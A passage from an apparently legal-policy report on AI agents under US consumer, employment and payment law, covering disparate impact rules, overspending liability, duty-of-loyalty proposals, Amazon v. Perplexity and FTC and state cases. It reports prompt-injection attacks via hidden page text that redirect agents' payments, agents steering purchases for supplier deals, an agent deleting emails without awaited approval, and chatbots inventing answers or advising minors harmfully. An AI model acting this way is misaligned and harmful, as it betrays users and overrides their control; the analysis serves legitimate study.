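California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing disparate impact test to software. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. Anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or defence, and a court can consider how good and how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found a ratio of 0.70 and did nothing about it could be worse off than one that fixed the problem.

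In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules under its Law Against Discrimination. They cover employment, housing, lending, contracting and places of public accommodation, and they discuss automated decision tools. Like California, New Jersey does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Its rules reach further than California's because they also apply to how a business treats its customers.

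Colorado's original 2024 AI statute would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The version enacted in May 2026 replaces that duty with mainly procedural requirements. From January 2027, people must receive notice when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. The attorney general enforces these duties, while discrimination claims depend on the state's older civil rights laws.

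The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. The warehouse employer would not be liable under the act without evidence that it discriminated deliberately. But the women could sue under an older Texas employment discrimination statute, which still allows disparate impact claims.

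Using the same agent might therefore lead to a strong claim in California and New Jersey and a demand for an explanation in Colorado, but not violate the AI statute in Texas. An employer hiring in all four states will probably have to keep data on race and sex to comply with the strictest state's law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that state laws may still require this data even as the EEOC proposes to stop collecting it.

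### Disclosure claims and the Earnest settlement

Some applicants avoid having to prove discrimination by suing over secrecy. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, they are suing a company whose software profiles and scores job candidates for employers. Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* describes allegations of opaque data scraping and automated "dossiers" that applicants never see. The plaintiffs rely on California law and the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers.

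Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must tell an applicant that it will obtain a consumer report and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute errors. A company that wilfully breaks the act owes each affected person between $100 and $1,000 even if they cannot prove a loss, and recklessness counts as wilful. Plaintiffs do not need statistics about race or sex or a theory of intent.

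The plaintiffs must show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which is roughly a business that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold collects outside data and sells employers a score, it fits that definition fairly well. If it only helps employers sort applications they have already received, it can argue that it is supplying software. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

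Winning would not make the selection fair, because an employer could disclose the score, obtain permission and still reject the same people. But an applicant who receives the report may learn that the software penalised a work gap, which is the kind of evidence required for a disparate impact claim.

Massachusetts combined disparate impact and disclosure claims in a case against Earnest, a student loan company that had used automated models to assess borrowers. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025. One model considered the default rate among former students of each applicant's college. According to the state, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card. The state further alleged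 that the company failed to test its models for disparate impact and gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

The college default rate shows how disparate impact can arise without intent. A lender might adopt it without thinking about race because it plausibly predicts repayment. But it judges applicants by how other people repaid their loans, and a lender that already knows an applicant's income and credit history may not need it. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to test its models and change how it oversees them. The case shows that a state can use a UDAP law, here together with the federal lending statute, to pursue unintended discrimination. A UDAP claim is less exposed to changes in federal lending rules. However, the settlement is not a ruling that Earnest broke the law, and the company used scoring models, not an AI agent.

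### Selections that disparate impact law may not cover

Many of an agent's decisions about people fall outside the employment, housing and lending statutes. Suppose the retailer's refund agent can also grant goodwill refunds to customers who really did miss the deadline. It approves 40% of requests from white customers and 24% from Black customers, perhaps because it responds better to a certain writing style. The ratio is 0.60, worse than in the warehouse example, and with enough requests the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

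Federal law gives these customers little protection. The public accommodations part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most shops. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race, but the Supreme Court requires proof of intentional discrimination. California's Unruh Act covers all kinds of businesses, but it also generally requires proof of intent unless the claim concerns disability.

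New Jersey is an exception because its disparate impact rules extend to public accommodations, which include shops. There, the retailer would have to justify the criterion that produced the gap. A rule that favours customers who are only a day or two late would be much easier to defend than one that rewards fluent writing.

A UDAP law might help elsewhere, on the theory that unequal treatment is an unfair practice. In 2022 the FTC used that theory against Passport Automotive, a group of car dealerships that allegedly charged Black and Latino customers more. But those customers paid extra. Someone denied a refund they had no right to has lost only a favour, which may not count as a substantial injury. The analysis would change if the retailer advertised that it treats every late request alike.

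A small change in a transaction can bring it under a stricter statute or take it out of one. If the agent lets some customers pay later, it is offering credit, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies. If it chooses freelancers instead of employees, Title VII generally does not apply, because it does not protect independent contractors. In either case, a business that wants to check its agent for discrimination must know which group each person belongs to. A retailer rarely records its customers' race, and if customers send their own agents to ask for refunds, the retailer may not even have names from which to estimate race.

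## When the agent acts for the consumer

Consumers now use their own AI agents to compare products, pay for them and argue with customer service. When an agent makes a mistake, the person who instructed it often bears the financial loss.

### What consumers' agents do

In April 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products Amazon doesn't sell from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon combined Buy for Me with other features as Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's full shopping history. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on sites where the user has an account.

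Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, can shop too. A month earlier, Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote that agents were already transacting and negotiating for millions of consumers, but they cited no count. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes an autumn 2025 meeting on payments by AI agents. Participants from banks, technology companies and consumer groups largely agreed that few such agents were in use but that rapid growth was close.

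Agents can also cancel and negotiate. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher imagine an agent switching a consumer's car insurer overnight and rebooking their holiday at a lower price. To switch insurers, the agent has to end one contract and enter another, and a mistake could leave the driver uninsured.

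### A $900 purchase under a $300 instruction

Suppose a woman tells an agent to buy an office chair for no more than $300 and lets it use her account at an online store, where she has saved a card. The agent buys a $900 chair. The store's page described the chair accurately, and nobody at the store knew about her limit.

The store can probably hold her to the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic agent can make a contract that no person has reviewed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. She chose the agent and gave it her account, so attribution would be easy to show. She might be better off if she had sent a human assistant, because a principal can escape a purchase that a legal agent had no authority to make, unless the principal gave the seller reason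 to believe otherwise. A court that treats the AI agent as her tool would treat the purchase as an order from her account, with no separate question of the agent's authority.

UETA also lets shoppers cancel an order if they made an error, such as typing 11 instead of 1, and the seller's automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must tell the seller promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A seller can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

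The rule fits the chair purchase poorly because it covers an error "made by the individual", and here the agent made the error. She could argue that the agent is her tool, so its error is hers. That argument is fair, since the store also treats the agent as her tool when it holds her to the purchase. But most online stores show the total before they accept payment, and the store would say this was a chance to correct the error, even though only the agent saw the total.

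If the rule doesn't apply, UETA defers to ordinary contract law, under which a buyer can rarely undo a purchase over a mistake that the seller had no reason to know about. A $900 chair is not a suspicious purchase, unlike ether at 250 times its normal price in the Singapore case. The result could change if sellers could see an agent's limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent currently presents its user's own credentials, so the seller can't tell when a request exceeds what the user allowed. They want standard digital credentials that show who controls an agent and what it may do. A store that received a $300 limit and accepted a $900 order would have reason to know of the mistake.

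She could also ask her bank to reverse the payment. If she used a debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit her liability for unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit, unless she gave that person the card or login and had not yet told the bank that their authority was over. The official commentary applies this exception even to someone who exceeds the authority they received. She therefore bears the full $900 if the agent or its supplier counts as that person, and also if the agent is merely her tool, because then nobody else started the transfer.

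The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A court could easily reason the same way about a consumer who gives an AI agent a card and a $300 limit.

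The card networks have voluntarily promised more than federal law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, cardholders have no liability for unauthorised transactions and have additional rights to reverse charges. This saves a theft victim up to $50 but does little for the chair buyer, because her purchase was probably authorised and the store delivered what it had described. Her bank might still refund her to keep her as a customer.

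The table shows how much of the $900 she would probably bear in four situations.

| What happened | Debit card, federal law | Credit card, federal law | Card networks' promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals her card and buys the chair, and she tells the bank the next day | At most $50 | At most $50 | $0 |
| Her agent spends $900 instead of $300 | $900 | Probably $900 | Probably $900 |
| She tells the bank that the agent may no longer pay, and it then buys the chair | Probably $0 | Uncertain; courts disagree about the effect of such a notice | $0 if the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised |
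| A fraudster hides text on a web page that makes the agent pay the fraudster | Uncertain | Uncertain | $0 if the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised |

In the last row, she can argue that the fraudster started the payment without her authority. The bank can reply that she gave her card to the agent, which made the payment.

The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that agents looking for lower prices may use newer payment systems, such as stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a steady value), which may lack the networks' protections. The association represents banks, which would have to pay for more generous refund rules, but its reading of the debit card statute matches the wording of Regulation E.

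She will most likely just send the chair back. With a 15% restocking fee and $60 for shipping, that would cost her $195. American law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds, so if the sale was final, she would have to keep the chair or resell it. In the European Union, she could withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and would normally pay only the $60. That right does not cover some things an agent might well buy, such as concert tickets and hotel rooms for fixed dates.

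The agent's supplier could have prevented the loss by giving the agent a single-use virtual card with a $300 limit, which would have blocked the payment whatever the agent decided. An enforcer could argue that it is unfair to let agents spend without such a cap, because the precaution is cheap and customers can't supervise a purchase they have delegated. The supplier would reply that customers can set up such a card themselves. That defence would be much weaker if the supplier had advertised that its agent always stays within budget.

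### When software reads the page

Bartholomew and Becher point out that rules requiring sellers to disclose facts such as a loan's interest rate or a biscuit's calories assume that a person deliberates at some point in the transaction.

If an agent signs a customer up for a subscription, the customer may never learn that a $5 trial becomes $40 a month. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, a seller that keeps charging online customers until they cancel must clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details and must obtain the customer's express informed consent. The seller could argue that the agent's consent was the customer's, but would find it harder to argue that the customer was informed. A cautious seller would email the terms to the customer and wait for a reply before the first full charge. The National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) lists a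 related open question: whether a website's terms of service bind a user who never saw them.

Agents also complicate the deception test's "reasonable consumer" standard. Since an agent can read all the fine print in a moment, sellers may argue that a footnote is now enough to correct a misleading headline. That argument should fail for any page that people also read. Even if an agent reads the footnote, it may not mention it to its user.

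A seller can also write text that only software will read, such as a false claim in a page's code that a coat is waterproof. If the agent repeats the claim to the buyer, the seller has misled a person in the ordinary way. If the agent buys the coat without mentioning the claim, no human may have held a false belief about it. A court might still find the claim likely to mislead, because the buyer relied on the agent, which relied on the text. Unfairness is probably the safer legal theory, since it depends on the buyer's loss rather than on what anyone believed.

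Experiments suggest that agents do not choose products as people would expect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had several AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those endorsed by the platform. Another agent then made small changes to product descriptions to suit the AI buyers, and some sellers gained substantial market share. Deception law does not forbid such changes if the new wording is true, even if the wording has little to do with the product's quality.

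Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found a different weakness by simulating a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. When the researchers had some businesses use fake credentials and hidden instructions, some models sent all their payments to those businesses, while others resisted. Both studies tested models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what a current agent would do. But anyone with access to the disputed agent could repeat the method by moving the products around and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

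### Bartholomew and Becher's proposals

Bartholomew and Becher want regulators to act before the design of these agents becomes fixed in ways that serve large platforms. They fear that a dominant retailer's agent will favour the retailer's own products, and that a biased algorithm will be harder to detect than a biased salesperson. They also see losses unrelated to price. An agent trained on past purchases may keep a person's tastes from changing. A gift means less if software chose it, and people who never compare products may get worse at judging claims in general.

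Under one proposal, standard labels would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations, and outside auditors would check the labels. Consumers could move their preferences and history to a competing agent, and switch automation off for decisions that matter to them personally, such as choosing gifts or boycotting products. The rules would expire after a set period unless legislators renewed them.

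People who delegate shopping to avoid reading about products are unlikely to read labels about the agent. The labels might still work if the auditors read them, and a false label would give an enforcer a simple deception case. Portability would probably do more for consumers, because a biased agent is hard to leave if no other agent has your shoe size, allergies and past orders. Existing law offers little help with the personal losses. Duller tastes are not the kind of substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires, and it is hard to see how a court would measure them.

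### A duty of loyalty

In Riedl and Desai's example, the agent picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because the agent's supplier has a deal with the seller, and the user loses $25. Over a million such purchases, users would lose $25 million.

Deception law already covers part of this. If the agent writes that $450 was the lowest price it found, the statement is false. In 2020 the FTC settled with LendEDU, a comparison website for student loans and other financial products, over allegations that it sold places in rankings it described as objective. A company that promises an agent will find "the best deal for you" while selling preference to retailers is in much the same position. The FTC's Endorsement Guides also call for disclosure of connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory apply to agents, but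 find it unclear how regulators would enforce them when an agent acts without involving the consumer.

They argue that disclosure would not be enough in any case, because users don't see the options an agent rejected. Instead, they want developers and deployers to owe users a duty of loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. The companies would have to:

- disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other deals that could influence the agent;
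- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses;
- obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as finance.

Courts are unlikely to create this duty from ordinary agency law, which requires the principal to control the legal agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore ask Congress to legislate, starting with healthcare and finance. They model their proposal on the federal pensions law of 1974, under which a company owes such duties only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The draft AI AGENT Act would similarly ban benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

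The ban on steering would add the most to existing law. A company can usually avoid a deception claim by disclosing its deals prominently, but a duty of loyalty could forbid the $450 purchase even after a clear disclosure. It would be hard to decide when steering materially undermines someone's interests, because the more expensive offer might have come with faster delivery or a better warranty. An investigator could rerun the request many times with and without the commercial deal in the agent's instructions. If the agent nearly always chose the $425 offer without the deal, delivery and warranty would be unlikely to explain the $450 purchase.

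The duty of loyalty would not cover every agent that serves its user badly. If an agent favours the top row because of something the model learned in training, no company has a conflict of interest to disclose, though the user may lose the same $25. A duty to test agents with reasonable care would fit that case better.

Enforcement would also need a public agency. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users can't see the breach and usually lose little. They would require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. One of their examples is an OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval.

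### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shopping agent is of little use if shops can block it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet assistant was shopping for a real person. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused that order within days and vacated it on August 4.

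The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, summarizes the court's account of how Comet, Perplexity's browser, works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

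The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It was also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. It added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

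The judges limited the ruling to "access" under the hacking statute and to the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The law firm WSGR advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. A company whose agent opens a shop's pages from the company's own servers might therefore lose a case like the one Perplexity won over Comet.

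MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That accusation could matter if it undermines the facts behind the court's ruling.

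Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial reason to block other companies' agents, because they compete with its own. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

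The August ruling protects companies that make agents more than it protects the people who use them. If it is the user who enters Amazon's site, the user may be breaking Amazon's terms. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through those terms. In comments published with McCarthy's account, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. Amazon seems more likely to close their accounts than to sue them. The court's reasoning would also help a store that wanted to hold the chair buyer to her $900 order, although the judges did not decide any contract questions.

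### Agents that hide the buyer

An agent can also conceal whom it is buying for. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a reader who wants a book on a stigmatised subject. The agent orders it through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has it delivered to a parcel locker. The shop can't connect the purchase to the reader's name, address or earlier orders.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that agents that hide their customers' identities would prevent discrimination. A shop that has no postcode, browsing history or name cannot use them to infer a customer's race and charge more. But anonymity would also prevent customers from proving any discrimination that did occur, because disparate treatment and disparate impact claims usually depend on comparing customers of different groups, and the shop's records would contain only anonymous agents. Federal courts dismiss complaints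 that lack specific facts, so a customer might lose her case before she could demand the shop's records. Mukherjee and Chang add that people who can't afford such an agent would remain visible, and discrimination would concentrate on them. They suggest subsidising the agents or requiring large platforms to offer them free.

Most of today's agents do not work like this. Comet, for example, shops in the user's own Amazon account, where the retailer already has the user's name and address. Even an anonymous system could disadvantage some groups. A shop might offer better prices to customers with expensive agents because those agents negotiate harder. If white customers were more likely to have such agents, they would pay less on average, even though the shop did not know anyone's race.

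Proof would be harder but still possible. Researchers could test for discrimination without the shop's data by recruiting buyers of known race, having each send an agent for the same product, and comparing the prices. A court could also order the agents' suppliers to produce their records of users. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that suppliers should keep audit trails and release them only with a judge's authorisation, though their proposal is aimed at fraud and other abuse.

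They also question whether shops should be free to refuse agents. They accept that a ban is presumptively lawful, but argue that it restores the shop's ability to discriminate, and they liken such bans to the laws that once forced free Black Americans to carry papers. The comparison is strained, because a shop that blocks every agent still serves the people who use them and may have good security reasons. Disabled customers might have a better claim. A blind shopper may use an agent because the shop's website is hard to use without sight, and the Americans with Disabilities Act requires shops to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers. Courts disagree about whether that duty applies to a business that exists only online.

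## What enforcers have brought so far

Amazon's suit against Perplexity is a private dispute. Public enforcers have mostly brought simpler cases, over what companies promised their AI would do. They have acted much less often over what an AI system did, which would be the issue in the refund example.

### How to read the record

News reports often fail to distinguish between the stages of a case. In an investigation, an agency collects documents and may never accuse anyone. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study. Mufarrige describes one such study, in which the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI.

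A complaint is an accusation that no court has yet tested. "FTC complaint" can also mean a request from outsiders for the FTC to act. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists a 67-page complaint of this second kind, about companion chatbots, alongside a €5 million privacy fine and several court settlements, although the complaint did not require anyone to do anything.

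In a settlement, a company accepts an order, usually without admitting the allegations, and other courts do not have to follow that order. The judgment in these cases is usually a sum that the parties agreed on, rather than one a judge set after hearing both sides, and the company may pay only a small part of it.

The FTC says customers of Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair, lost nearly $50 million. The court orders contain judgments of $48,597,538 but suspend part of that amount because the defendants could not pay it. One manager had to pay $35,000 and a related company $43,000, while the two co-chief executives had to sell assets including a house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, nonetheless calls the case a $50 million settlement and says the FTC has recovered nearly $51 million from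 companies that lied about their AI. That total seems to add the alleged losses of Growth Cave's customers to $930,000 from another case.

It also matters whether a case concerns a company's claims about its AI or what the AI did. One way to tell is to ask whether there would still be a case if the company had described its product accurately. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that the company employed no lawyers and had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a lawyer's. If DoNotPay had advertised honestly, the FTC would have had little to allege. The refund agent's false deadlines, however, would be deceptive even if the retailer had never advertised the agent.

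### The FTC's cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases, one of which it had filed in June. The table lists these five and the main cases that followed. Most entries come from the FTC's announcements and court papers, including its case list. The sums for accessiBe and Click Profit come from Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sum for FBA Machine from DiResta, and the terms for Evolv from Everything-PR.

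| Case | Announced | What the FTC alleged | Legal basis | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | June 2024 | Promised income from online shops that used AI | Section 5, Business Opportunity Rule, Consumer Review Fairness Act | Settled, with a ban on selling business opportunities | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | Claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer | Section 5 | Settled; had to warn past subscribers | $193,000 |
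| Ascend Ecom | September 2024 | Much the same as FBA Machine | As for FBA Machine | Court halted the business and appointed a receiver | At least $25 million in alleged losses |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | September 2024 | Much the same as FBA Machine | As for FBA Machine | Settled in May 2025, with a similar ban | Assets handed over for refunds |
| Rytr | September 2024 | Offered a tool that could write fake reviews | Section 5 | FTC set the order aside in December 2025 | None |
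| Evolv | November 2024 | Overstated what its AI weapons scanner could do | Section 5 | Settled; some schools could cancel contracts | None |
| IntelliVision | December 2024 | Claimed that its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | Section 5 | Final order | None |
| accessiBe | January 2025 | Overstated how well its AI made websites accessible | Section 5 | Settled | $1 million |
| Growth Cave | February 2025 | Promised large incomes and misdescribed its "AI software" | Section 5, with refunds sought under Section 19 | Settled in January 2026, with a ban on selling business opportunities | $48.6 million judgments, partly suspended |
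| Click Profit | March 2025 | Falsely claimed to use advanced AI, among other things | Section 5, among others | Judgments in August 2025 | Over $20 million in judgments |
| Workado | April 2025 | Claimed 98.3% accuracy for its detector of AI text | Section 5 | Final order in August 2025 | None |
| Air AI | August 2025 | Made false promises about earnings, refunds and its sales agents | Section 5, Telemarketing Sales Rule, Business Opportunity Rule | Settled in March 2026 | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable |
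| CMG Media and two partners | May 2026 | Sold an AI listening service that did not exist | Section 5 | Final orders in August 2026 | $930,000 |

The Business Opportunity Rule requires people who sell ready-made businesses to back up their earnings claims. The Consumer Review Fairness Act stops companies from using contracts to silence bad reviews. Alston & Bird (2024) lists both among the legal grounds for the online-shop cases.

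The CMG case involved no actual AI system. CMG and two smaller firms told business customers that "Active Listening" would pick up conversations through people's smart devices and use those conversations to target advertisements. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and instead resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The two smaller firms also faced a "means and instrumentalities" count for supplying CMG with misleading marketing material. DiResta describes the FTC narrowing this theory, although Nair cites DiResta as evidence that the agency is using it more often. DLA Piper considers the count in the CMG case a traditional use. The FTC made the orders final in August 2026.

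The legal basis affects how much money the FTC can get. For about forty years the agency won most refunds in fraud cases by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this section does not authorise refunds for Section 5 violations. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) repeats the agency's request that Congress restore the power. If a company has broken one of the agency's rules, the FTC can still seek refunds directly under Section 19. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order and then sue for the money. DLA Piper notes that the FTC would have had to do this with CMG.

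### Air AI's sales agents

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) named Air AI, five related companies and three owners, and put consumers' losses at roughly $19 million. Air AI sold what it described as autonomous sales agents. It told buyers that the software could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, sound like a real person and take actions on its own across more than 5,000 applications. It also claimed the software could do "the entire job of a full time agent" with "zero management".

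An "Access Card" cost $15,000 to $30,000 and combined business coaching with software that was supposed to include the sales agent. A licence to resell the agent to other businesses cost up to $100,000. Some Access Card holders never received the agent. Those who did often found that it could not place calls, book appointments or take down an email address. They also had to write out an answer to every question a customer might ask.

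One licence holder spent months building a test agent for a construction company, meant to answer questions about a few floor plans and schedule meetings with potential buyers. The agent read aloud parts of its script that were not meant to be spoken, and hung up on people. When someone asked a question he had supplied no answer for, it made one up. He decided he could not show it to the company.

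The FTC cites this episode as evidence that the agent was hard to resell. None of the complaint's four counts alleges that the invented answers broke the law. Two counts allege deception under Section 5, over promised earnings and refund guarantees. Another applies the Telemarketing Sales Rule to the Access Card, and is the only one to challenge claims about how well the services worked. The remaining count concerns the licences and the documents that the Business Opportunity Rule requires. If the construction company had used the agent with house buyers and the agent had described a garage that did not exist, that answer could itself have been deceptive, but the FTC does not allege that anything like this happened.

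The refund promises were much easier to disprove. One version of the contract guaranteed Access Card buyers their money back if they did not earn at least double the price within six months. In August 2024 an owner emailed several customers that the company was completely out of cash, but it kept selling licences.

The parties agreed on a settlement in early 2026, and in March the FTC asked the court to approve it in an *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026). According to the FTC, the order includes an $18 million judgment, but the defendants must pay only $50,000, about a quarter of a cent for every dollar consumers lost. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and making unsupported earnings claims. The agency's summary includes no requirement to test an agent or check what it tells people, so the owners could apparently sell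 the same software again if they described it honestly and did not market it as a business opportunity.

### Has the FTC acted over an agent's own conduct?

In August 2026 Nair reported that the FTC had brought at least 13 cases since launching Operation AI Comply, all of them about marketing and none about how the software behaved. The table broadly supports this. But the number matches DLA Piper's count from May, which covered only "AI-washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. If Nair relied on that count, the finding is partly circular, because the count would have excluded any cases about how the software behaved.

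Cases about how an AI system is used are a better test of existing law than cases about how it is advertised. The FTC's case against Rytr partly qualifies, because the agency objected to the reviews that Rytr's tool could produce, but the agency has abandoned that case. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned the company's use of facial recognition software. The software wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted some of them. It only raised alerts, so it was not an AI agent, but the FTC's theory that Rite Aid lacked reasonable safeguards could also apply to a company that uses an agent.

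The FTC also came close to a case about a chatbot's behaviour. In January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department over alleged risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman when the administration changed days later, objected. No public lawsuit appears to have followed.

Little has changed since August. In October the FTC began sending more than $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026). Mufarrige had listed Cleo among the agency's AI actions, but the case concerned cash advances and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The refunds are about seven times the total that DoNotPay, accessiBe, Air AI and CMG had to pay. The FTC is also investigating safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News (October 2026), but does not appear to have sued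 either company. So Nair's finding still holds for AI agents, though not for every kind of AI.

### State cases

Texas reached the best-known state settlement over an accuracy claim. In September 2024 its attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged under its UDAP law that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure and to tell customers about known risks.

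The advertised rate would have been very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A vendor that has tested its refund agent on a few thousand conversations should therefore not advertise such a low rate, even if the agent made no mistakes.

The Texas case concerned a company's claim, and the state did not allege that any patient had been harmed. Other states have sued over what chatbots told people. In June 2025 Utah sued Snap, alleging among other things that its chatbot, My AI, had advised a test user posing as a 15-year-old on how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged children to harm themselves. Both states sued under their consumer protection statutes.

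Florida brought the broadest case on June 1, 2026, suing five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, the state alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide, while OpenAI marketed it as safe. Florida is seeking damages, an injunction, the return of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

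According to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, three of the ten counts in the state's complaint allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under Florida's UDAP law. In another count, Florida uses the same law to argue that breaking federal rules on children's data is unfair. The rest are mainly negligence and product liability claims, along with fraud over OpenAI's statements about safety.

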